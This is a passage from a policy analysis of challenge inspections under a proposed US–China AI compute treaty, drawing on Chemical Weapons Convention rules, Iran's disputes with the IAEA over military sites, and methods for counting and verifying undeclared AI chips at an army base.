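The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the inspected state 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Executive Council calls for a visit. During that time, other parties may monitor the site, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets a slower timetable. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry, usually an airport. If the team arrives as early as the rules allow, the deadlines are as follows:

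| Time after the state learns the location | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | The team is at the point of entry |
| 24 hours | The inspected state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 hours | The team is at the perimeter and takes over exit monitoring |
| 120 hours | The team has access inside the perimeter |

At the perimeter, inspectors can log, photograph and film the traffic, and take air and soil samples. They can also search departing vehicles, except personal cars, but they may not search people. If the state won't open a vehicle fully, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation.

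This timetable is sensible for a chemical plant, where contaminated pipes and soil will still be there after five days. At the hall on the army base, it would give the owner a full day before anyone had to record departures, and the inspected state could keep the record itself for the second day. The crews in the example could have emptied the hall before the inspectors reached the gate.

The exemption for people and personal cars would also be a problem, because a car can carry a server or two and someone could carry several loose chips in a backpack. The draft is better here because it allows officials to search people and vehicles.

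However, the draft's 24-hour deadline is less strict than it looks, because the state may be warned before the clock starts. A government that first uses the draft's ordinary dispute procedure must notify the other side, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The council has no deadline for considering a request, just as the JCPOA set no limit on the period before its well-known deadline. If the inspected state sits on the council, it will know about the request before the vote.

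The draft also doesn't specify who would reach the site in time. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach a declared data center within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but that standard can't apply to an undeclared site. A team flying in from abroad could use up most of the 24 hours traveling.

### The first hours at the army base

How soon someone starts checking the exits matters most in the army-base case. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 26 crews that start work as soon as the state learns of the request.

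| Exit checks begin after | Servers already gone | H100s left on the site |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 104 | About 9,200 |
| 6 hours | 312 | About 7,500 |
| 12 hours | 624 | About 5,000 |
| 24 hours | 1,248 | Almost none |

Even after 12 hours, the chips still on site would be about 300 times the draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. Removing half the evidence would not be enough, just as it would not be for someone trying to clean uranium out of a workshop. But inspectors would lose this advantage within a day, whereas uranium particles can last for years.

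Exit checks can start within a few hours only if inspectors are already in the country. The inspectors who monitor declared data centers could do the checks, since the agreement would station them in the country anyway. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of the gates at AI data centers as highly feasible within two years, and existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. But both sides can install and test the system in advance at those sites because they are declared. At the army base, inspectors would have to bring everything with them.

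Inspectors would also need a perimeter they could watch. If Parchin were a circle, its boundary would be 22 kilometers long. A boundary drawn tightly around one hall might be only a few hundred meters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state proposes the perimeter, but it may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can offer a wider one and argue about it for days. If inspectors ended up at the main gate of the base, the army could move the servers to a storeroom across the runway. Inspectors would therefore need the right to search every building inside the perimeter that is large enough to hold the servers.

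The draft's rules on moving chips would make exit checks more useful. Since owners may not move AI chips without notice and approval, inspectors who found a truckload of undeclared H100s at the gate would have evidence of a violation without entering the hall. But the draft lets owners make emergency transfers on safety or security grounds and report them afterward. The agreement should suspend that exception at any site under inspection. If the army refuses to open a truck, the agreement should also require the truck to stay on the site until the inspection is over.

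Exit checks can't do much to stop data from leaving. A drive fits in a pocket, and searching hundreds of soldiers thoroughly enough to find one would cause a lot of friction for little benefit, since the model could already have left over the network. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors may also want to monitor network traffic for this reason. At a military site, the army would have good grounds to object to that monitoring. The inspectors should concentrate on keeping the chips in place and accept that they may lose the model.

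Once the exits are under control, it matters much less whether inspectors enter the hall after one day or five. The inspectorate could give the army several days to cover equipment unrelated to AI, in exchange for checks at the gate within the first few hours. That would probably be easier for an army to accept than immediate entry, and it would protect the evidence better than a 24-hour deadline with nobody at the gate.

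## Military sites, state secrets and claims of sovereignty

Gate checks can stop chips from leaving an army base, but inspectors still have to enter the data hall, and an army has better reasons than most owners to keep foreigners out. Over the years, Iran argued that military sites were outside the IAEA's mandate, that a visit had to wait for an agreement on procedure, that Iranian law prohibited entry, and that inspections helped spies and bombers. The legal texts contradict Iran's claims about the mandate and national law but partly support its claim about procedure. The fear of spying has a real basis, because American intelligence used weapons inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s.

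### Iran's refusals in 2015

In the spring of 2015, Iran and the six powers were finishing the JCPOA. On May 20, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, ruled out inspections of any military site and interviews with nuclear scientists, according to the *Belfer Iran Brief*, a Harvard news digest. The six powers had reportedly given Iran a list of scientists they wanted the IAEA to question (Al-Monitor (2015)). President Hassan Rouhani said the next day that Iran would never sign a deal that opened its military secrets to anyone.

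Iran's negotiators were less absolute. Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, had said on May 15 that the IAEA's visits were not inspections but "managed access" for environmental sampling. According to leaks from lawmakers, he had told a closed session of parliament that Iran accepted such access to military sites. He denied accepting "inspections" but confirmed that he had described procedures for managed access. A June issue of the Belfer Center's *Belfer Iran Brief* reports the army's reply, in which the deputy chief of staff, Massoud Jazayeri, rejected even managed and restricted visits. Amano answered that Iran had already agreed to provide access to sites, documents and people.

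Araghchi's distinction follows the Additional Protocol quite closely. At a place where the state has reported nothing, inspectors start by taking environmental samples. They may go on to visual observation and radiation detectors only if the results are inconclusive. An AI agreement couldn't copy this order, because chips leave no residue to sample, so inspectors would have to start with visual observation.

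Parliament then passed a bill that prohibited access to "military, security and sensitive non-nuclear sites", as well as to documents and scientists, according to Eurasia Review's *Iran Parliament Bans Access To Military Sites In Nuclear Bill*. In the final vote on June 23, 214 of the 244 lawmakers present supported it, though RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted that Khamenei had final authority on nuclear matters. Iran concluded the JCPOA three weeks later, and in September Amano entered the disputed building at Parchin. Iran's public refusals had evidently left room for a compromise, so an inspectorate shouldn't drop a well-founded request because a general has publicly rejected it.

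### The quarrel of 2017

The argument resumed in August 2017, when Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, traveled to Vienna and asked whether the IAEA was prepared to visit Iranian military sites. She cited past covert activity at military sites and universities (DW's *US wants IAEA to inspect Iran military facilities* (2017)). According to Majidyar's *Tehran Raises Concern about Haley's Vienna Visit* (2017), Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, asked Amano in a letter not to give sensitive information to Haley or any other third party. An Iranian government spokesman dismissed the American demand as a "dream" (PBS NewsHour's *Iran rejects U.S. demand for inspection of its military sites* (2017)).

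According to RFE/RL's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Can Visit Iranian Military Sites*, Amano replied that the agency had access to all locations "without making distinctions between military and civilian locations". But IAEA officials said they had no plans to ask for a visit, because they had no reason to suspect banned activity and the United States had given them no new evidence. Diplomats added that the agency had to avoid appearing to work for other countries' spy agencies.

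Amano repeated his position to the IAEA Board in September (Middle East Institute). Ali Akbar Velayati, an adviser to Khamenei, accused him of inventing a right to inspect military sites (MEMRI, 2017). In October, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that neither the JCPOA nor the Additional Protocol obliged Iran to open such sites, and noted that Amano hadn't asked to see any (Majidyar, 2017, *Iran Rules out Inspection of Its Military Sites in Defiance of U.S.*).

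Haley pressed for visits without naming a site or a suspicion, which is the kind of fishing expedition Iran complained about, and Iran refused a request the IAEA had never made. The agency was right not to ask without evidence, but the longer inspectors stay away from military sites, the easier it becomes to claim they have no right to go there. Yearly quotas would help by making visits to military buildings routine.

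### Whether military sites are exempt

Iran's safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities anywhere on its territory, regardless of who owns the building. The word "peaceful" does not exempt material simply because the military holds it. The standard agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, but only if it arranges this with the IAEA beforehand, so a state can't claim the exemption later for material it hid on a base.

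The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2018), a Washington think tank that opposed the JCPOA, argues that both the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol authorize visits to military sites. The IAEA interprets them the same way. Mohammad Jamali, an Iranian official, partly agreed, saying that a request would be valid only under the Protocol because the JCPOA did not mention military activities (Financial Tribune).

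In the JCPOA, which the UN Security Council endorsed, the parties agreed that access requests would "not be aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". They would have had little need for that promise if military sites were exempt. Still, the clause gave Iran a fair ground for objecting to a particular request if it could show that the real target was a military secret.

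The United States has accepted less inspection for itself. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, allows it to exclude activities of direct national security significance. This is legal because the NPT treats the five recognized nuclear powers differently from other states, but an AI agreement between the United States and China would not have that distinction. If it exempted military sites, each country could legally hide chips there. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes no such exemption, but it would be safer to state explicitly that challenge inspections may include military bases.

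### Waiting for an agreement on procedure

Iran argued in 2012 that a visit to Parchin should follow an agreement on the whole investigation, and this argument had more legal support. Under the Additional Protocol, a state may ask for written arrangements on how inspectors will use their rights, but the inspectors can go ahead while the two sides negotiate. But by 2012 Iran no longer applied the Protocol and the Board had not made the visit compulsory, so access depended on Iran's consent. The Security Council, however, had ordered Iran in 2010 to give the IAEA access without delay to every site the agency requested.

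Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by writing a standard procedure for military sites into an annex. The inspected state could propose changes for a particular base, but the standard procedure would apply if the two sides did not agree on them within, say, two days.

### National law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified an old rule that a government can't use its own law to excuse a failure to carry out a treaty. Iran's parliament was free to withhold ratification of the Additional Protocol, and did, but it couldn't cancel duties that Iran had accepted in 1974. The same objection applies to Iran's 2025 law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

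The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 similarly lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. Nobody has tested this provision in a challenge inspection. If Congress passed the same exception for AI inspections, China would have a strong reason to pass one too. An agreement should therefore require both countries to remove conflicting laws before it takes effect.

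### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN commission UNSCOM searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear inspections. UNSCOM borrowed many of its inspectors from governments and depended on those governments for intelligence. In January 1999, American officials told *The New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission.

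In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein, which UNSCOM's inspectors had investigated for hiding weapons. How much the inspections contributed to the choice of targets is still disputed. UNSCOM never went back to Iraq, and the UN employed the staff of its successor directly so that they would not answer to their home governments.

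Iran's accusations became harsher after the bombing of June 2025. Iran accused the IAEA of double standards and Grossi of "partiality and passivity" over the Israeli attacks, according to Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* called Grossi an Israeli spy. Nobody has shown publicly that inspectors supplied targets for the bombing, and Iran had itself declared the main sites.

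Alvira, who has worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, thinks Iran should have answered the agency's questions instead of attacking its credibility. But Alvira points out that Israel struck one day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance and used the finding as a justification, although such a finding does not prove that a weapons program exists. An inspection can therefore contribute to an attack even if the inspectors do no spying, and governments will take that into account when deciding whether to admit them.

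Data centers are already military targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips in declared facilities partly because other states could disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. Under their draft, both governments would therefore know that the inspectorate's records could also be used to choose targets.

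### How managed access works

Managed access lets inspectors answer their question while the inspected state protects everything else. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for it to protect safety, commercial secrets or information useful for building nuclear weapons. Its restrictions must still leave inspectors able to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more practical list. The inspected state may:

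- remove sensitive papers
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems
- limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present
- have inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

If the state closes a room, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way.

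New START inspections show how well covers can work when inspectors have a narrow question to answer. The host could cover the warheads on a missile, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. If the host said that a covered object wasn't nuclear, inspectors could check with a neutron detector, which revealed nothing else about the design.

Much of this would carry over to AI, but the rules on computers would have to change. A chemical inspector loses little if the host covers its computers and logs them off. Inspectors in a suspected data hall are there to see the servers, so the army should be able to cover almost everything except the servers.

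Random choice also has limits. Suppose the perimeter contains 40 small rooms besides the main hall, and the army has put chips in some of them. The table shows the chance that inspectors open at least one room with chips in it.

| Rooms with chips | Inspectors choose 8 of 40 | Inspectors choose 20 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| 4 | 61 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 | 92 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

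Inspecting randomly chosen rooms is likely to find chips spread over many rooms, but unlikely to find chips kept in a single closet. It fails completely if the army can exclude rooms from the selection, because the army would put the chips there. Inspectors therefore need separate proof that each excluded room contains no chips.

### When the evidence and the secret are the same

Classified data centers have lawful uses, and a chip that analyzes satellite photographs for an army looks exactly like one that is training a banned model. Daley argues that, for this reason, evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. He borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell from anything civilian, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a plant full of trade secrets. A training cluster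 is somewhere in between, because it is big enough to find but may serve companies, spies and soldiers. A monitor who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

Daley adds that better analysis can make states less willing to admit monitors. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had better tools to interpret them. The inspected state would plan for the worst case and hand over less. That would leave more doubt about its compliance, so the other side would demand more access.

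This argument is plausible, though Daley offers no measurements of the effect's strength. His remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify for itself what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is conjecture that anything similar would work against a hostile government.

The problem is most serious when monitors continuously watch how a state uses its chips. Inspectors at the army base have a much narrower task, because the draft treaty prohibits more than 16 H100-equivalents in an undeclared hall whatever they compute. They need to see the hardware but not the work it does. If an agreement limited only training, they would have to examine that work at a classified site. Even negotiators who care only about training therefore have a reason to limit undeclared hardware too.

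### Keeping AI chips off bases

Scher and Thiergart propose separating AI data centers from sensitive military facilities, which they rate as highly feasible within one to two years. Most inspectors would then not need to approach a military base, and no army could pass off a large AI cluster on a base as a routine facility.

The United States is opening military land to private AI data centers. In October 2025, the Air Force offered companies land for them at five bases, with leases of up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Most of the land, 2,115 acres, is at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the service tests aircraft. The Washington Times reported in April 2026 that the Army had also chosen companies to build and run data centers on its land. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defense analyst at the Center for a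 New American Security, told Defense One (2025) that she was concerned about private companies being so close to exercises and test facilities. The Air Force would be much more concerned about inspectors who came at China's request.

These projects may be easier to separate from the bases than they look. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that the data centers will mainly serve commercial customers and that the Air Force doesn't guarantee that it will use them. The government could fence off each leased parcel, give it a separate gate and declare it like any other commercial site.

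Separation would help less with a hidden data hall, because someone would still have to enter the base to check whether the army was obeying the rule. Separation would also be a real sacrifice for armies that want to keep their AI nearby and under guard.

### Fewer inspectors and more instruments

In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues allow foreign inspectors less physical access to declared sites that matter to national security, but allow more automated monitoring there. They expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring of their data centers, but warn that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair.

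*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one form such monitoring might take. A secure device attached to each AI chip would check how the chip was used. The data center could stay cut off from outside networks, and only a minimal statement of compliance would leave it. The paper acknowledges that this reveals nothing about secret data centers or those without the devices.

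Instruments can be as intrusive as human inspectors. In Iraq, monitoring cameras provided cover for eavesdropping. An army would want to take apart any foreign device before letting it near classified chips, and the other side would then want proof that the army hadn't altered it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were still two to five years away.

This approach is promising for classified data centers that a state has declared, and the agreement could offer it as a reward for declaring them. A state that reported a military cluster on time would get the lighter rules. If inspectors found the cluster through a challenge inspection instead, the state would have to accept full physical access.

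### A plan for the army base

The plan below assumes that officials are already checking the exits. The deadlines and numbers are suggestions.

| Stage | What the army may do | What inspectors get |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Name up to two rooms to keep closed, with a combined area of at most 50 square meters | A floor plan of every building inside the perimeter, to compare with the outside dimensions |
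| Days 1 to 3 | Remove papers, turn off screens, and cover weapons, radios and maps | A guarantee that servers, cables and cooling pipes stay in place and uncovered |
| Day 3, main hall | Set the route, provide escorts and ban phones | A walk down every aisle, with a view of every rack |
| Day 4, other rooms | Cover unrelated equipment before each visit | Every room with heavy power or cooling lines, plus half of the others at random |
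| Day 4, closed rooms | Keep the team out | Entry for one inspector whom both sides trust, or other proof that no cluster is inside |
| Departure | Check all notes and keep the instruments | A written record that both sides sign |

Inspectors can guard against secret rooms by comparing the floor plan with the building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for declared data centers, based on how nuclear inspectors verify a facility's design. Inspectors could study a declared site's plans in advance or watch its construction, but at the army base they would first see the plans on day 1, so they would need time to measure the building.

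The inspectorate could bring two identical sets of instruments. The army would pick one to take apart, and the inspectors would use the other and leave it behind. The inspectors should be permanent employees of the inspectorate rather than officials on loan from governments, to avoid a repeat of UNSCOM.

The closed rooms are the weakest part of the plan. Fifty square meters could hold 250 H100-equivalents at the density Koopmanschap and Barten give for a large cluster, about five per square meter. On the draft's assumptions, that many would pass the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 47 days. The army might show that the power supply to a closed room is too small to run more than 16 chips, but that wouldn't rule out chips in storage. One trusted inspector looking in from the door for a minute would establish more than the power supply evidence.

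If the hall turned out to be an ordinary military computer center, the requesting state would learn little more than it could guess from the cooling plant. The inspectors would report that they had found no undeclared cluster and state how many rooms they hadn't seen, without describing the computers. They would give a count and a location only if they found more than 16 H100-equivalents.

The draft treaty would have to change for this to work. It requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results. Anything an inspector took off the base could therefore reach the rival's intelligence service. The detailed notes should stay on the base in a container sealed by both sides, and be taken out only if the two sides dispute the result.

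Each government could try the plan on one of its own bases before signing an agreement. Britain held practice challenge inspections at its military sites while countries were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In an AI version, one team could hide a few servers and another could act as inspectors and look for them. The military would then learn which of its secrets the inspectors had noticed.

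## What inspectors can establish inside the building

In Iran, inspectors found uranium particles that were inconsistent with official statements, years after the work had stopped. Training a banned AI model leaves no such traces, so inspectors inside a suspected data center have to find the hardware, its records or the people who ran it.

Uranium work is hard to conceal because every process releases some material, even from tightly sealed equipment (European Commission Joint Research Centre). Laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium on a swipe (IAEA). A speck of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, so one speck can be enough. Laboratories can also tell whether the uranium was enriched by measuring the proportions of uranium-235 and uranium-238 in a speck (IAEA). Both isotopes decay so slowly that the result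 would be the same decades later.

A chip used to train a banned model looks the same afterward as one used to forecast the weather. A chip's working memory empties soon after the power goes off. Files on a drive last longer, but the owner can erase them or remove the drive.

Inspectors need to determine whether the hall contains AI chips that the state should have declared, whether anyone has used them, and whether that use broke the agreement. Counting chips answers only the first question. Meters and logs can help show use, but inspectors usually need the owner's code and data to establish what the chips computed.

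### The order of the visit

Inspectors should start with the evidence that disappears fastest. The table gives a possible order for the army base.

| Step | What it can prove | How it can mislead | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the power and network state | Whether the hall is running | The army may have stopped the work or started a harmless task | When the base's computers are busy and which sites they serve |
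| Count and identify the chips | Whether the hall exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents | Some chips may be in another building, or labels may be false | The size and type of the army's hardware |
| Compare power and cooling capacity with the hardware | Roughly how many chips the hall could support | Spare capacity may be backup or room for growth | Weak points in the base's power supply |
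| Trace the links between chips | Whether the chips could share one large task | Scientific simulations need similar links, and cables are easy to remove | The design of the cluster |
| Preserve the logs | When the machines ran and how heavily | The army controls the computers that wrote the logs | Users, projects and schedules |
| Interview staff separately | Contradictions, or leads to missing equipment | Staff may rehearse their answers or make honest mistakes | Anything the staff know |

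The plan for the base gives the army until day 3 before anyone enters the main hall, so inspectors should attach a power meter to the hall's supply cables on day 1, with the army watching. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a spy could extract data from a running AI model if the meter took 1,000 readings a second. The meter therefore has to record only averages over several minutes, which wouldn't carry that risk and would still show whether the hall was busy.

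The servers should stay on while the army disconnects the hall from outside networks, so that nobody can erase them remotely. If the hall supports live military operations, the army will probably refuse to disconnect it. In that case, inspectors could at least record which lines are active.

Inspectors can count servers easily, but identifying the chips takes longer because they sit under large metal coolers. Inspectors can open a random sample of servers and compare the serial numbers with the state's register. Since labels can be false, they could also ask the army to run a short test program on an isolated server and time it. This would show how powerful the chip is without revealing what the army normally uses it for.

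Harack and colleagues think inspectors are very unlikely to learn highly sensitive information just by looking around a data center. They would see the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. That is reassuring for a commercial site, but on an army base the amount of hardware may itself be secret.

Comparing a hall's capacity with its contents can reveal missing equipment. Ten thousand H100s need 10 to 13 megawatts, so a hall with a 12-megawatt supply could power about that many. If its servers draw only 3 megawatts, the gap needs an explanation. There is often an innocent one, because many data centers install two complete power supplies in case one fails, and a 12-megawatt installation of that kind would support only 6 megawatts of equipment. Inspectors need the wiring diagram as well as the transformer ratings to tell whether the supply is duplicated.

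Fast links between racks show that many chips could train one model together. Their absence proves less, because the army could have removed the cables. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. Under the draft treaty, chips that share a location count as one cluster even if they have been disconnected.

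Inspectors can preserve logs without taking them off the base. The army runs the files through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and the inspectors keep the string. If a dispute arises later, the army shows the files to people whom both sides have approved, who check that the files produce the same string. This method, called a cryptographic commitment, exposes any later editing, but it can't show that the logs were accurate when the string was made. Inspectors should compare the logs with records from other equipment and offices, such as running-hour counters on chillers, repair tickets and delivery books at the gate. An army could forge all of these records, but it would have to keep them consistent with the logs and with one another.

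Baker and colleagues list many people who might know about an undeclared cluster, including builders, maintenance crews, guards, suppliers and procurement staff. Technicians might remember the chips without knowing what the chips were computing. Researchers are more likely to know that, and large models need many researchers. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3, though they expect AI to reduce the number of people such projects need.

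Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and usable at short notice, but aren't sure how well they would work. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about using them in high-stakes disputes, because a state can choose loyal staff and keep witnesses away. They also doubt that a state would agree to interviews that might reveal its secrets. Iran's refusal to let inspectors question its nuclear scientists supports their view. On a base, inspectors should use repair tickets and entry records to choose for themselves whom to interview, and ask narrow questions such as which racks a technician serviced in October. Keeping the interviews the same length would make it harder to identify anyone who had talked.

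### Why a banned use is the hardest to prove

Running a finished model, called inference, uses the parameters set in training without changing them. Training and inference both consist mostly of the same multiplications on the same chips, but training also calculates how to adjust each parameter and usually requires more communication between chips.

Training and inference can be hard to tell apart in practice. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model generates many answers and the developer adjusts it to favor the better ones. Much of the computation is therefore inference, even though the purpose is training. A large model in ordinary use may also need many linked chips.

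Even a complete record of when the chips were busy leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose chiller and power records show that 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips may achieve anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their top speed, depending on the task and how well the engineers have set it up. On the earlier assumption of 989 trillion operations per second for each chip, the possibilities include:

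| What the chips were doing | Total computation | Training that counts toward the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 1 percent of top speed | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training at 40 percent | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training at 90 percent | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Running a finished model at 40 percent | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | None |

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, so the same month of activity could be a training run at 23 times the limit or no training at all. Detailed power readings would narrow the range, but Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such readings could not yet reliably identify the type of work, even when the owner wasn't trying to disguise it.

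Inspectors would get the best evidence by repeating part of the training. The developer would save the training data, the code and copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments of the training on computers they trusted and check that they arrived at nearly the same parameters. Harack and colleagues propose protecting the developer's secrets by doing this in a neutral data center that both sides build and guard, where neither can see the other's data.

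That could work at a declared site, where the owner has a reason to keep good records. The owner of an undeclared data center has good reason not to keep them, so inspectors may never learn what the chips there computed.

### What Baker and Harack expect from inspections

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that, if fully developed, could check both declared work and hidden clusters without the other five. The table shows the layers as they stood in 2025, with an added assessment of their use in an undeclared hall.

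| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Use in an undeclared hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | Limited versions existed, with doubtful security | Only if the owner left them switched on |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Needed design work and testing | None for past work |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work | Needed design work and testing | None for past work |
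| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start quickly | Could expose the hall and its purpose |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions | Could start quickly | Useful if the state allows them |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and intercepts | Already in use | Could find the hall without the state's consent |

Baker and colleagues place inspections for undeclared clusters not among the six but among 15 supplementary methods that are either narrow in scope or clearly possible to evade. An owner might hide a site so well that no one knows to request a visit. If developers spread their training over many small clusters, no inspectorate could visit them all.

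This ranking is reasonable for searching a country for hidden chips, but it places visits too low for settling a specific suspicion. When a tip and satellite images point to one hall, walking through it is the most direct way to count the chips.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar view for practical reasons. They expect inspectors to check a data center's hardware thoroughly at the start, return after repairs or for a challenge inspection, and make occasional random visits. Frequent full checks are not feasible because there are millions of AI chips in the world.

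The two papers disagree somewhat about how soon better tools could arrive. Harack and colleagues thought that devices outside the chips might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but Baker and colleagues warned that the strongest network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Harack and colleagues estimated that a complete system would take about a year for a few key data centers, and one to three years of intense effort for wider coverage.

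Security features inside the chips already exist, but a hostile state could probably defeat them. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features and related security hardware. An army has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not design the version in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

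*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, rates physical inspection as usable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The rating is based on earlier papers and the IAEA's example, which are weaker evidence than a trial in a working data center. The review also describes a four-level scale for auditing AI. The highest level combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips, and the scale's creators consider that level infeasible for now. Inspectors could already walk through the hall on the base and count servers, but they would have trouble detecting a sophisticated deception.

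### If the chips are there

Suppose inspectors count 1,250 servers with eight H100s each, and none of the serial numbers is on the register. This would establish a violation of the draft's hardware limit, but not that anyone trained a banned model, and the inspectors' report should treat the two separately. If the inspectors had no evidence of training but accused the army of it anyway, the army could dispute that claim and draw attention away from the chips.

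The next task is to stop further use of the chips. For declared sites, Scher and colleagues propose that owners switch off chips whenever inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use, and that inspectors or approved devices confirm that the chips stay off. The same rule should apply to newly discovered chips once inspectors have preserved the logs. The state could then explain where the chips came from and what they were used for.

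Serial numbers may lead inspectors to other sites. If inspectors find 1,250 servers and a seller's records show that the same middleman bought 2,000, another 750 are still missing. Inspectors would also need to trace serial numbers if they found only 200 servers in a hall that could power 1,250. Those 200 would prove a violation, but most of the cluster might be somewhere else.

An army that has a lawful use for the chips will want them back. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centers built in shipping containers. Inspectors would check the containers and fit them with monitoring devices before the army moved them to a secret location. Until such a method works, the state would have to declare the hall and accept inspectors there.

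### If the hall is empty

An empty hall with 10 megawatts of power and cooling shows that someone could have run about 10,000 H100s there, but not that anyone did. The army might have finished the building before its computers arrived, or export controls might have kept them from arriving at all. At Parchin, inspectors also found a refurbished building without the equipment they were looking for, and neither side could prove its account.

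An empty hall is more suspicious when few innocent owners have one like it. Suppose the earlier building, with two suspicious signs and a 13 percent chance of being a hidden AI data center, has an empty hall, and that half of all cheating owners would empty theirs before inspectors entered. If 20 percent of comparable innocent buildings are also empty, finding no computers raises the chance of cheating to only 27 percent. If 2 percent are empty, the chance rises to 79 percent. These rates are invented, but inspectors can look for evidence of which case applies.

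The cooling plant is the best place to start. Chillers and pumps often have counters that record their running hours, and these should be low in a hall that never opened. Marks on the floor, cut cables and used air filters would suggest that equipment had been there. If power records show a steady 10-megawatt load that ended two hours after the inspection request, the army would need to explain both the load and its timing. An innocent owner might turn off a data center for repairs but would rarely remove the equipment the same day.

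None of this evidence identifies the equipment as AI hardware, because conventional servers leave the same marks and put the same hours on a chiller. Inspectors should ask where the machines went and examine some of them there. An army that moved ordinary servers can show them to inspectors, although an army might also present servers that were never in the building. Delivery records and serial numbers would help expose such a substitution.

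For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose a request for clarification, then a focused investigation. More intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the state's declared clusters, or partial penalties could follow. Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from getting away with several violations that each look uncertain. Such a penalty would be unfair after one empty hall with an ordinary explanation, but more defensible if three halls all cooled down on the day of a request.

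Whatever the investigation finds, inspectors can leave a sealed meter on the hall's power supply to make it hard to use the hall secretly again. The meter would reveal almost nothing while the building was unused, but if the hall later drew several megawatts without prior notice, the inspectorate would have a reason to return.

### If the army says it is an ordinary supercomputer

The army might instead show inspectors a hall full of running computers and say the machines forecast weather or simulate weapons. Armies have such computers, so inspectors would first have to examine the chips to judge the claim.

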